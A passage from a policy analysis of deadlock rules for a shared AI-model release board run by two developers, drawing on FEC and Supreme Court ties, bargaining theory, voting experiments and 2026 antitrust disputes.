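Cooksey and colleagues argue that the 64% figure exaggerates the division. Commissioners often propose motions they expect to lose, either to test support or to record their first preference. The figure also leaves out 168 matters that at least four commissioners resolved with a single vote outside these meetings. Including them lowers the 64% figure to 46.7% and the 14% figure to 10.3%.

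They also object to counting every vote with fewer than four in favour as a deadlock. In one case a motion to dismiss lost by one vote to five, and the commissioners then unanimously pursued the case and obtained a substantial penalty. The commission itself treats four votes against a motion as a decision.

In 2016 the three Republican commissioners found bipartisan agreement in 86% of 394 votes. Ravel replied that this count was misleading because it included votes to approve minutes, promote staff and impose routine fines.

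For a developer waiting to release a model, the most relevant measure is how often a case ends without the board agreeing on anything substantive. The rival figures are fairly close. Ravel gives 12.5%, Cooksey and colleagues give 10.3% or 14%, and Weintraub (2019), in *Supplementary Responses*, gives 16% of the matters discussed in closed meetings. Ellen Weintraub, then the commission's Democratic chair, wanted more enforcement, so she had no reason to understate how often this happened.

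These rates are well below the 50% expected if two blocs each decided by coin toss. Most complaints are probably easier to judge than a coin toss implies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission Nomination Background* (2022) cites a study that found agreement in most votes from 1990 to 2018, but an increase in deadlocks since 2009.

### Why deadlocks became more common

The commission had six seats and a four-vote requirement in both 2006 and 2016, yet Ravel found that the share of matters closed because of a deadlock rose from zero to 12.5%. Public Citizen's *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing* counts individual enforcement votes and shows a steeper rise in the share that split, from 0.9% in 2003 to 27.4% in 2017. Part of that increase comes from a fall in the total number of votes, from 1,036 to 274, but the number of split votes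 also rose, from 9 to 75.

*The Positive Power of Three at the FEC* (Moore 2025) traces the change to 2008, when three new Republican commissioners took office and began voting as a bloc against major enforcement cases. Moore supports stronger enforcement, but the Congressional Research Service's data are consistent with his account. In every deadlocked enforcement vote during the new commissioners' first year, Democrats voted for more enforcement and Republicans voted against it. Of the 24 deadlocks, 17 were ties, and in the other 7 at least one commissioner did not take part.

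The trend later reversed. Of the matters Cooksey and colleagues examined, the share that split on every substantive vote fell from 24% in 2019 to 13% in 2022. Equal seats and a high threshold make deadlock possible, but how often it happens depends greatly on who holds the seats and whether they vote as a bloc. The founders of an AI board therefore can't estimate the frequency of ties from the voting rule alone.

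A count of formal votes can also miss disagreement. The Congressional Research Service found no deadlocks on the four sets of rules that came to a vote in 2008–09, but suggested that commissioners might delay voting on proposed rules until four commissioners supported them. On A and B's board, a postponed vote could keep a model off the market as long as a tie would.

### What ties did to enforcement

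Deadlock forced the commission to reject a settlement that the accused group had already signed and, in another case, to refund a penalty that a former congressional candidate's campaign had already paid. An AI board could avoid similar reversals by voting before a developer spends money on a launch. The vote would decide whether the developer has met specific conditions.

The possibility of a tie can also weaken decisions that pass. Ravel describes commissioners who deadlocked on investigating an entire allegation and then agreed to a narrower investigation or a smaller settlement. Penalties in matters under review fell from more than $5.5 million in 2006 to $595,425 in 2016. The decline fits Ravel's account of commissioners accepting less to get a fourth vote, but it doesn't show how much money deadlocks cost the government, because a few large cases can change a year's total.

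Repeated ties can also act as informal rules. Campaigns learned what would go unpunished by watching which allegations three commissioners refused to pursue. Under a permitting default, A could likewise learn which risks its own representatives would defend, even if the board had never approved a standard for them.

### How a different motion reversed the effect of a tie

The campaign-finance statute has no rule for handling a complaint after a tie. In 2007 the commission adopted a policy of dismissing cases that a majority did not vote to pursue. If someone challenges such a dismissal, the federal appeals court in Washington treats the reasons of the commissioners who opposed the case as controlling, as it explained in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. FEC*. Three of the six commissioners can therefore supply the agency's legal reasons.

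Moore argues that this confuses two motions. If a motion to investigate fails, the complaint should stay open until the commission passes a separate motion to dismiss it. A commission directive also required four votes for dismissal, so a 3–3 split could keep a case from either advancing or closing.

In 2018 Weintraub began using the four-vote requirement to help complainants. After a tied vote on investigating, she and her allies withheld the fourth vote needed to dismiss the complaint. By law, a complainant can sue the commission if it fails to act within 120 days. Defending that lawsuit also takes four votes, and Weintraub's side again withheld its support. The complainant could then win by default. If the commission still did nothing within 30 days of the court's order, the complainant could sue the alleged violator directly.

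Under this plan, a three-to-three split, which had previously protected the accused, could expose them to a private lawsuit. Weintraub's votes prevented the commission from authorising a defence ten times, and six of the resulting lawsuits against alleged violators were still in court in August 2024. The plan stopped working in August 2022, when a new Democratic commissioner, Dara Lindenbaum, joined and supplied the fourth vote to close the cases.

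Republican commissioners said the tactic caused chaos. Two Republican campaign committees, NRSC and NRCC (2025), argued in a court brief that the law requires four votes to enforce but not to dismiss. District judges disagreed about whether a failed motion to investigate ended a case. In October 2024 the full appeals court threw out an earlier ruling in a related dispute and agreed to rehear the case, according to the FEC.

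An AI board could have the same argument if its charter specified only that a tied motion fails. A's request to release a model might then count as refused or remain pending. If the charter also let A release the model after 60 days without a decision, A would benefit from keeping the request open, while B would want the board to record a refusal. The charter should therefore specify what happens to the request as well as to the motion.

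### The commission without enough members

The Federal Election Commission lacked the quorum to vote on enforcement for more than a year, so it could not even reach a tie. It lost its quorum when a resignation that took effect on 30 April 2025 left it with three commissioners. Garrett counts this as the fourth such loss and reports that the earlier ones lasted between six and nine months. Only two commissioners remained by February 2026, when President Trump nominated two Republicans, according to Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* (2026).

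NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reported that after a year without a quorum the Federal Election Commission (FEC) still couldn't investigate, issue fines or write rules. On 30 April 2026 its chair, Broussard, urged the White House and Senate to act on the two nominations. Broussard (2026) wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four." Public Citizen reported figures from Broussard showing that stalled enforcement matters had risen from 154 to 307 in a year.

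An empty seat helps whoever benefits from the default outcome. At the Federal Election Commission (FEC), that is usually the accused, who avoids civil enforcement at least until the quorum returns. On an AI board where the default is to block, it would be the rival of the developer waiting for approval.

### Where the comparison with developers fails

FEC commissioners judge other people's past conduct, while A and B's representatives would judge their own employers' unreleased products. A delay could cost one company sales and help the other, so each company's representatives would have a stronger financial reason than the commissioners do to vote as a bloc. But many of the commissioners' disputes are about what campaign-finance law should require. Test results might settle more of the disagreements between A and B, if both companies trust the tests.

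Congress also deliberately accepted some risk that deadlock would leave campaign violations unpunished, because it feared that the party in power would selectively prosecute the other. Developers might similarly value the protection deadlock gives them from a rival, but a tie that allowed a dangerous release could harm many people who had no vote.

Ties at the commission usually favour the accused, so its record is also mostly about a permitting default. It provides some evidence of how such a default can weaken enforcement, but little evidence of how many safe models a blocking default would delay or whether developers would comply with one.

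### Equally divided courts

When the US Supreme Court splits evenly, the lower court's judgment stands, so the default outcome varies from case to case. The tie sets no precedent for other cases. Because the Court has nine justices, a tie usually occurs only when a seat is vacant or a justice withdraws.

After Justice Antonin Scalia died in 2016, two tied Supreme Court votes left lower-court rulings in place, with opposite effects on the policies in dispute. In *Friedrichs v. California Teachers Association*, the lower court had upheld the fees that public-sector unions charged workers who had not joined, so the unions could continue charging them. In *United States v. Texas*, the lower courts had blocked President Obama's plan to shield millions of immigrants from deportation, so the plan stayed on hold.

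A developers' board could copy this by letting an independent evaluator make the first decision on each model. The evaluator's decision would stand unless four of the six representatives voted to change it, so a tie would block a model that had failed the evaluator's review and permit one that had passed. This would be better than always releasing or always refusing models when the vote is tied if the evaluator's mistakes did less harm overall than the mistakes made under either fixed rule.

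The lack of precedent is also useful because the same question can be decided later. In 2018 a full Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Janus v. AFSCME* that the Constitution forbids the union fees that the 2016 tie had left in place. If A and B tie on one model, they could likewise leave the underlying safety question open for the next model.

The court is a weaker comparison than the FEC for two reasons. The parties to a lawsuit don't appoint the justices, whereas A and B would choose the people who vote on their models. And a vacancy on the court ends when a new justice arrives, while a two-developer board with equal seats has an even number of votes when every seat is full.

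## How defaults work when members have unequal stakes

Equal seats give A and B the same number of votes on a release that may benefit one company ten times as much as it harms the other. The default outcome then determines which company has to persuade the other, and sometimes whether the model is released.

A member's stake in a motion depends on the default, so defaults are easier to compare if we measure each developer's gain from deployment relative to no deployment, which is the same under both. Suppose A has built two safe models. Releasing the first would earn A $100 million and cost B $10 million in lost customers. The second closely copies B's best product, and releasing it would earn A only $10 million and cost B $100 million.

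If each bloc votes for its employer's profit and the companies can't pay each other, the default decides both cases.

| Model | Blocking default | Permitting default |
|---|---|---|
| First: A +100, B −10 | Not released, so the companies forgo a joint gain of 90 | Released, for a joint gain of 90 |
| Second: A +10, B −100 | Not released, so nobody gains or loses | Released, for a joint loss of 90 |

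B refuses everything under a blocking default, and A releases everything under a permitting one. If the two kinds of model are equally common, the two defaults work equally well for the companies as a group. If the first kind is more common, a permitting default works better.

### Paying for consent

Under a blocking default, A could offer B money to approve the first model. B would want at least 10 to cover its loss, and A would pay up to 100. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gives the standard prediction of where they would settle. Nash required that no other possible deal be preferred by both parties, and that parties in identical positions get identical results. He also required that the result not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains, or on options they would have rejected anyway. The only solution that meets all these conditions maximises the product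 of the two parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

If A pays B an amount p, A gains 100 − p and B gains p − 10. The product of these gains, (100 − p)(p − 10), is largest when p is 55 and each company gains 45. The product is then 2,025, compared with 2,000 for a payment of 50 or 60.

Under a permitting default, A releases the first model without paying B, because B would have to offer A at least 100 to avoid a loss of 10. B has the larger stake in the second model, so it pays A to keep that model off the market under a permitting default. Under a blocking default, B keeps it off the market without paying.

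| Model | Default | Result | Payment | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Blocking | Released | A pays B 55 | 45 | 45 |
| First | Permitting | Released | None | 100 | −10 |
| Second | Blocking | Not released | None | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Permitting | Not released | B pays A 55 | 55 | −55 |

Once the companies can pay each other, the default no longer affects which models are released. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining costs nothing, people reach the same efficient arrangement whoever starts with the legal right, but the owner of the right gets paid. A blocking default gives B the right to stop A's release, and B can sell that right. Changing from a permitting to a blocking default moves 55 from A to B for either model, so the founders could still fight hard over the default.

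The even split assumes that both companies bargain equally well. A company with an expensive finished model sitting idle may be in more of a hurry than its rival. If B could get two-thirds of the joint gain of 90 from the first model, A would pay 70 and keep 30.

### Hidden stakes and bans on payment

Bargaining can fail if the companies don't know each other's stakes. Suppose a release would cost B 10, and B knows only that A's gain is equally likely to be 20 or 100. B names one price and refuses to negotiate. If it asks for just under 20, A always accepts and B profits by about 10. If it asks for just under 100, A accepts half the time, and B's average profit is about 45. B therefore asks for the higher price, and half the time the model stays unreleased even though a deal to release it would have left both companies better off.

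A fee of 15 written into the charter would fix this example, because both companies would gain from the release whichever figure was right. But the founders could set such a fee only if they knew that A's gain always exceeded B's loss. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side's stake is private and either could be larger, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee the efficient result without outside money. A has a reason to understate its gain, and B has a reason to overstate its loss.

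A ban on payments brings back the results in the first table. The founders may still want a ban, because a representative who can sell her vote has less reason to read the test results, and because payments between competitors create legal problems. The companies would probably find substitutes for money, such as a later launch date, cheaper computing or a vote on another matter. These are harder to trade than cash, so some deals worth making would fail.

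### People outside the board

These calculations include only A and B. Suppose releasing a model would earn A 100 and B 20, perhaps because B licenses it, but would do the public 300 in expected harm. Both blocs would vote for release under a blocking default, and neither would move to stop it under a permitting default. Payments don't help either, because the companies have no disagreement to settle. Commercially, GPT-4 was a case like this, since Microsoft and OpenAI both stood to gain from it.

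Payments can even remove a protection the public had only by chance. Suppose the first model, worth 100 to A and −10 to B, would also do 200 of harm to outsiders. B refuses consent to avoid its own loss, which keeps the model off the market. Once payments are possible, B sells its consent for 55 and the model is released.

Outsiders can also lose from a refusal. B would lose from the second model largely because its customers would find something cheaper or better. If those customers would gain 150, releasing the model would produce a net gain of 60 across A, B and the customers (10 − 100 + 150), yet under a permitting default B would pay A to withhold it. A board that maximised its members' joint profit would sometimes act as a cartel by blocking such releases.

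Somebody has to bring outsiders' interests into the decision. If A had to pay for the expected harm, through legal liability or compulsory insurance, releasing the model that does 300 of harm would lose A 200, and A wouldn't ask to release it. Independent members could also vote in the public's interest, though they would have to estimate the harm themselves.

### Profiting from a delay

A rival can gain from its vote without defeating the motion. Suppose B's new model will be ready in three months. If A releases now, A gains 100 and B loses 10. If A has to wait three months, it gains 40 and B gains 30, because the two products arrive together. The delay leaves A 60 worse off and B 40 better off.

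B can get its three months by asking for another round of tests, which looks the same as caution. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model clears it. Economists have studied the general strategy since Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, whereas a price war costs the attacker money from the start.

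If payments are allowed, A would pay B between 40 and 60 to skip the extra tests. The Nash bargaining solution sets the payment at 50, so B can earn money by agreeing to avoid the delay.

Founders could limit the loss by allowing a release if the board hasn't decided within 30 days. If A's losses build up evenly over the three months, A would then lose at most about 20 instead of 60 from a delay by B. The same deadline would also cut short a review in which B had found something wrong. Neither A nor the public can easily tell whether B is stalling or has found a real problem, though it would be suspicious if B asked for more tests only when a model competed with its own.

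### Trading approvals

Each company on a shared board will eventually want approval for its own models. Suppose A and B take turns submitting safe models, and each release earns its developer 100 and costs the other 10. If there were only one review, the rival would vote no. Over many reviews, A can approve B's models for as long as B approves A's, and refuse everything after the first veto. When B approves one of A's models, it gives up 10 now for the chance to gain 100 at the next review. B does better by approving if it values money at the next review at least a tenth as much as money today.

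Reciprocal leniency recovers the joint gain of 90 that a blocking default would lose, without payments or even discussion between the companies. But it protects dangerous models for the same reason it protects safe ones. If approving a risky model would leave the reviewer 70 worse off, perhaps because an accident would damage the whole industry, companies can still sustain this leniency if they value the next review at least 70% as much as the current one. Their calculation doesn't include harm to the public. A board working this way would have no deadlocks on its record, and outsiders couldn't tell it from a board that had reviewed only safe models.

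A case from the car industry is fairly similar. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaning up emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The agreement spared each carmaker the expense of keeping up with a cleaner rival. Investigators could find that agreement, but two developers could be lenient with each other without one.

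Leniency breaks down when one side has little to gain from it. If B rarely builds a model powerful enough to need a review, A has few chances to retaliate against it. A company that plans to leave the board after its next release also has no reason to keep approving its rival's models.

### Who makes the proposal

Nash's solution treats the parties alike, but a charter may give only one of them the right to propose terms. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget offers voters one figure, which they can accept or reject. The official can get more when the default, the budget that applies if they reject the offer, is worse for the voters. Suppose the typical voter wants to spend 50 and dislikes overspending and underspending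 equally. She will accept anything up to 70 if the default is 30, and anything up to 90 if it is 10.

On A and B's board with a blocking default, releasing the first model creates a joint gain of 90. If only A may propose terms, it offers B just over 10 and keeps almost all of the gain. If only B may propose terms, it asks for just under 100. The payment of 55 is midway between these two amounts.

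The default also affects the conditions a member can obtain. Suppose A gains 100 from a release, and each day of further testing reduces that gain by 1. Under a blocking default, B can propose up to 100 days of tests, and A will accept because the alternative is no release at all. If the charter allowed release after 40 days without agreement, B could get no more than 40 days.

In real bargaining, proposers are usually less greedy. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment in which groups of three divided 240 points by majority vote. One member proposed a division, and each rejection cut the total by 57 points, leaving 183 after the first. Proposers offered more equal shares when the rules made it harder to work out who was in a weak position. Members of a real board would often be unsure of that too.

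A proposer who can make several proposals in a row may do much better, as *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) shows. Suppose three developers are due to receive fee rebates of 30, 20 and 10, and the board's chair wants the money for the board's own budget. Each of her proposals needs two of the three developers' votes, and whatever passes becomes the default for the next proposal. The reasoning runs backwards:

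- With one proposal left, she takes the 30 and leaves the others as they are. Those two have no reason to object.
- With two left, the developer who expects to lose the 30 will accept any token payment. The chair needs only one more vote, so she can take a second rebate as well.
- With three left, two developers expect to end up with nothing. Their votes are enough for her to take everything.

The paper proves that three rounds are enough whenever a motion needs no more than two-thirds of the votes, regardless of the first default. The proof assumes that members look ahead perfectly and that only the chair makes proposals. The result doesn't extend to unanimity, where each member can keep what the default gives it. B's veto on a two-developer board therefore protects B from this kind of manipulation. A three-developer board that decides by majority should let every member make proposals.

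### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

A board's decision often stays in force until the board changes it. Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper modeled this in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016). Two parties, whose interests sometimes agree and sometimes conflict, repeatedly face the same choice. The last decision stands unless both want to change it.

Suppose A and B now require strict tests for minor updates, and looser tests would save each of them 5 this year. There is an even chance that next year looser tests would earn A a further 20 and cost B 40. If the board relaxes the rule now, A will veto any return to strict tests. B would gain 5 this year but lose an expected 20 next year, for an expected net loss of 15. B therefore votes against a change that would help both companies this year.

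Dziuda and Loeper found that members with very similar preferences can vote as if they were bitterly opposed, because each considers its future bargaining position. If members are patient enough, the board may stop responding to events altogether. Members are usually better off with a sunset clause, which returns the rule to a fixed default after a set time. If the loose tests expired after a year, B could safely agree to them and both companies would save 5. A lower voting threshold also helps because it makes mistakes easier to undo, but a two-developer board can't lower its threshold without giving up the requirement that both companies consent.

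Sunset clauses are harder to use for a product already on sale. A's first model might be worth 100 at launch and 300 a year later, after businesses have built services on it. If its permission expires and needs B's votes to continue, the payment to B under Nash's solution rises from 55 to 155. A would foresee this and might not launch. Customers, who don't vote, could lose the service while the companies negotiated. Sunset clauses therefore suit testing standards better than permissions for individual models, unless a model's danger is likely to grow with use.

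### Weighting votes by stake

If members can't pay each other, the founders could give more votes to those with more to lose. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson showed in *On the Weights of Nations* (2006) that a union of countries gets the largest total benefit from a series of yes-or-no votes when each country's voting weight is proportional to its expected stake. A country's expected stake is how much it gains or loses on average depending on whether a decision goes its way. Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim similarly showed in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (2014) that founders can't do better than a weighted majority when only the members themselves know how strongly they feel. Without payments, any member can exaggerate how much it cares, so a rule can't respond to claims of intensity on a single vote.

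Weighting votes by average stake maximises the developers' joint profit, but on a two-developer board it ends the review. If A's average stake in decisions about its own models is 100 and B's average stake in those decisions is 10, A gets ten times B's votes and can approve any of its models over B's objection. B would have the same control over its own models.

The weights become useful only when someone on the board represents outsiders. With weights of 60 for A, 40 for B and 70 for a group of independent members, any two could outvote the third, so all three would have equal power on the Banzhaf index despite their unequal weights. If the expected harm to the public justified a weight of 150 for the independents, they would decide every vote on their own.

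The founders would also need a measure of stakes that developers couldn't easily manipulate, since each developer would exaggerate its own. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, weighted votes by how much each member used the system. Forethought reports that important decisions at first needed American support plus another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over some European members. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, and the United States no longer needed European votes. A European member could therefore delay a decision but had less to gain by holding out for long. Use is a poor measure for an AI board, though, because the company with the most customers is not necessarily the one most affected by a particular release.

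Voting weights reflect only a member's average stakes, so member A would have the same votes on a minor update as on the most important model in its history.

### Votes that members can save

Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, let members show how much they care about each decision. Every member gets the same number of votes and can spread them over several motions. The side that casts more votes on a motion wins it.

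Suppose A and B each have two votes to use on the two models from the first example. A puts both votes on the release worth 100 to it, and B puts both on stopping the release that would leave it 100 worse off. The first model is released and the second is blocked, which is the best outcome for the two companies combined. B would still prefer a blocking default if all the models were A's. But if B also submits two models, with the stakes reversed, each company gains 100 from its own valuable release and loses 10 from its rival's, for a net gain of 90. Under a blocking default without payments, both would get nothing.

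The gains are smaller when members don't know what will come up next. Suppose the two companies face two decisions in turn, and are equally likely to agree or disagree on each. Each company values getting its way at a random amount between 0 and 100, which it learns only when the decision arrives. The best strategy is to spend both votes on the first decision if it is worth more than 50, and otherwise to save both. Each company can expect about 78 in total, compared with 75 if it had to use one vote on each decision and a coin flip settled ties. If the board could always favour the side that cared more, the figure would be about 83. Storable votes therefore achieve a little over a third of the possible improvement.

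Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey tested the idea in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (2006). Participants in committees of up to six people received a stock of votes for a short series of decisions and learned privately what each decision was worth to them. They cast more votes when the decision was worth more, as the theory predicts. They didn't follow the best strategy exactly, which is hard to calculate for larger groups, but their total earnings came very close to what the theory predicted. A board's members probably wouldn't need to understand the mathematics to benefit from storable votes.

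Casella, Palfrey and Raymond Riezman later ran an experiment on committees with a permanent minority. With storable votes, the minority won some decisions, mostly those it cared about strongly and the majority didn't, and the group's total earnings fell little or not at all. This would matter to the third developer on a nine-seat board if the other two regularly voted together.

On a safety board, B may have used up its votes on commercial matters by the time A submits a dangerous model, a problem these experiments left out. A could cause this deliberately by first submitting several releases that B would strongly oppose. The founders could limit storable votes to lesser questions, such as the order in which the board reviews models, and keep a separate rule for serious danger.

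### Experiments on vetoes and delay

If a board needs every developer's consent, it matters how often people with a veto use it. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, compared majority and unanimity rule in an experiment on dividing money. One group member proposed a division and the others voted on it. If the proposal failed, the group faced a new one, and the delay was costly. Individuals rejected more offers under unanimity and groups lost more to delay, although standard theory predicts immediate agreement under both rules.

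Fewer proposals pass under unanimity than under majority rule because the proposer needs more votes and because each member becomes choosier. Suppose a proposer faces two other members, who each accept 90% of offers. Under majority rule the proposer needs only one of them, so 99% of proposals pass. If the proposer needs both, 81% pass. If having a veto also leads each member to accept only 80% of offers, 64% pass. These acceptance rates are illustrative, but Miller and Vanberg found both effects. One likely reason members are choosier under unanimity is that they can't be left out of the next offer, whereas someone who rejects an offer under majority rule can be.

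Miller and Vanberg (2014) varied the size of the group in their second experiment, reported in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*. Proposals failed more often in large groups than in small ones under both rules. They had expected unanimity to increase failures more in large groups, but it didn't. This suggests that the founders of an AI board could reduce delay by keeping the board small, but wouldn't remove the extra delay caused by giving every member a veto.

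Giving only one member a veto also has drawbacks. In *Veto Power in Committees* (2010), John Kagel, Hankyoung Sung and Eyal Winter found that groups took longer to agree when one member had a veto, and that the other members gave way more readily than the veto holder. A developer that owns the weights of a model its partner wants to use is in roughly the veto holder's position.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) reports similar games with AI models in place of people. Where the players' interests conflicted, majority rule led to a change in 15 of 24 games, while unanimity led to a change in only 2, both of which benefited everyone. Unanimity also reduced how often groups harmed an excluded member, by 41.7 percentage points. The players sometimes vetoed offers that would have helped them all, but did so less often when they had better information. In a set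 of 60 paired games under unanimity, 26 reached a mutually beneficial agreement only when the players saw vote counts as well as a reminder of the threshold, and one did so only when they saw the reminder alone. Language models may not bargain like company representatives, but telling members how close a failed motion came to passing is easy to try.

Long deadlocks may also turn people against the veto. In a Uruguayan experiment, participants could keep a rule that let a second decision-maker block changes, or pay 24 pesos to let one person decide alone. They were more willing to give up the rule when it caused gridlock, according to *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (2023). A developer with a finished model might similarly decide that leaving the board was worth the penalty.

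The results of these experiments are better evidence about delay than about safety, because neither the people nor the language models in them were deciding whether a product might injure somebody else.

### Antitrust law

In most of the arrangements described above, competitors decide together what one of them may sell. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning a court condemns them without hearing the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a pact to hold back AI models looks much like one.

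Safety may not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would harm people who never bought their products, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

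Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and much more if they all sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with the same auditor, whose tests can trigger a pause, are easier to defend, although one company's failed test may still stop another's work. A board on which A and B vote on each other's releases is probably closer to the formal agreement. It also needs commitments, notices and penalties to make a pause work, and Felstead warns that these same features prove that an agreement exists.

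Payments would make the legal position worse. When B pays A 55 to keep the second model off the market, two competitors have agreed not to compete and split the proceeds. In a similar case, *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the maker of a brand-name drug had paid would-be competitors to delay their cheaper versions. The Supreme Court held that such payments can break antitrust law and told courts to judge them under the rule of reason. The drug companies were at least settling a patent dispute, whereas B would have no patent to protect. A's payment for permission to release the first model looks better, because customers get the product, but a court might still ask why a company must pay its competitor to enter the market.

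What members discuss in meetings can also raise antitrust concerns. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities, but not for talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development. Representatives voting on a release would almost certainly need to know its planned date.

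The companies disagreed in September 2026 about whether they needed special permission. Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei was asking about a coordinated slowdown, while Lehane was describing safety talks.

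US officials were mostly wary of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was speaking for himself, told an audience that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He was considering new guidance and offered to meet any frontier developer, but said on 17 September that none had asked (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

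The day after Woodward spoke, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company). They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, making paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence was Amodei's essay and the other executives' public replies to it. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but still consider the alleged agreement unlawful. A board's recorded votes would be far better evidence of an agreement than social media posts.

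Lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law protects restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt themselves by talking about a slowdown. He told Clubic that they could have presented common safety procedures as the goal and any delay as a side effect. A board's charter would also be safer if written the same way, with members voting on whether a model has passed agreed tests rather than on when it should go on sale.

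New guidance would help companies understand what the federal antitrust agencies intend to do, but it wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for ideas for a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit protection for work on AI safety and security. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

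A law that required developers to hold back dangerous models would remove most of the risk, because the developers would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. Until then, a shared board's lawyers would probably tell it to ban payments between members. B would then be free to block the first model, and the two companies would forgo the gain of 90.

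## Ways to end a deadlock

If antitrust lawyers stop A from paying for B's consent, the two developers need another way to end a deadlock. The table lists the main procedures, starting with those that leave A and B the most control. It assumes that the board has six seats and that A wants to release a model.

| Procedure | Who starts it | What happens meanwhile | Who decides | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
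| Second vote after new tests | A, by submitting the results | The default applies | The same six representatives | A resubmits until it wins, or B keeps asking for more tests |
| Escalation to chief executives | Either bloc | The default applies | Both chief executives, who must agree | They trade a safety objection for a commercial favour |
| Limited deployment | Any representative, by a motion | The default applies until the motion passes | The same six representatives | A expands the trial into a full release |
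| Falling threshold | Nobody: a deadline triggers it | The default applies until the deadline | The members, with fewer votes needed | The side that needs fewer votes waits |
| Casting vote | Nobody: a tie triggers it | There is no wait | The chair or an added seventh member | One company controls the appointment |
| Outside panel | Either company | The default applies | A majority of the experts | A company picks friendly experts or blocks appointments |
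| Arbitration | Either company, by notice | The default or an interim order applies | One or more arbitrators | Both companies exaggerate their demands |
| Government decision | Either company or the government | The default or a temporary order applies | An official or a court | Companies lobby, or officials play favourites |

The company that benefits from the default outcome has no reason to hurry, and it will bargain according to what it expects to happen after a deadlock. If B knows that a tie will go to a panel that is equally likely to approve or refuse, its veto is worth less. In the earlier bargaining example, the price of B's consent would fall from 55 to 27.5.

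### New tests and a second vote

The simplest response to a tie is to gather more evidence. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, A and B disagreed on 194, of which 32 were dangerous. Suppose they add one independent test that, like each developer, passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. A pass lowers the chance that a disputed model is dangerous from 16% to 4%, and a failure raises it to 61%. Either result should change some honest voters' minds.

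Further testing won't change the vote of a representative who is voting for commercial reasons. The board can easily find this out by asking both blocs, before the test, to write down which result would change their votes. If bloc B can't name one, more testing is pointless and the case should go to the next stage.

A and B also need to agree on who runs the test. A won't want B's engineers studying an unreleased model, and B may not trust A's own figures. OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's public models in 2025 and published the results. But Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that a deal to probe each other's models collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan considers this a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. The 2025 tests suggest that this claim is too strong, though running one friendly round of tests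 is easier than signing a contract for all future ones.

### Escalation to the chief executives

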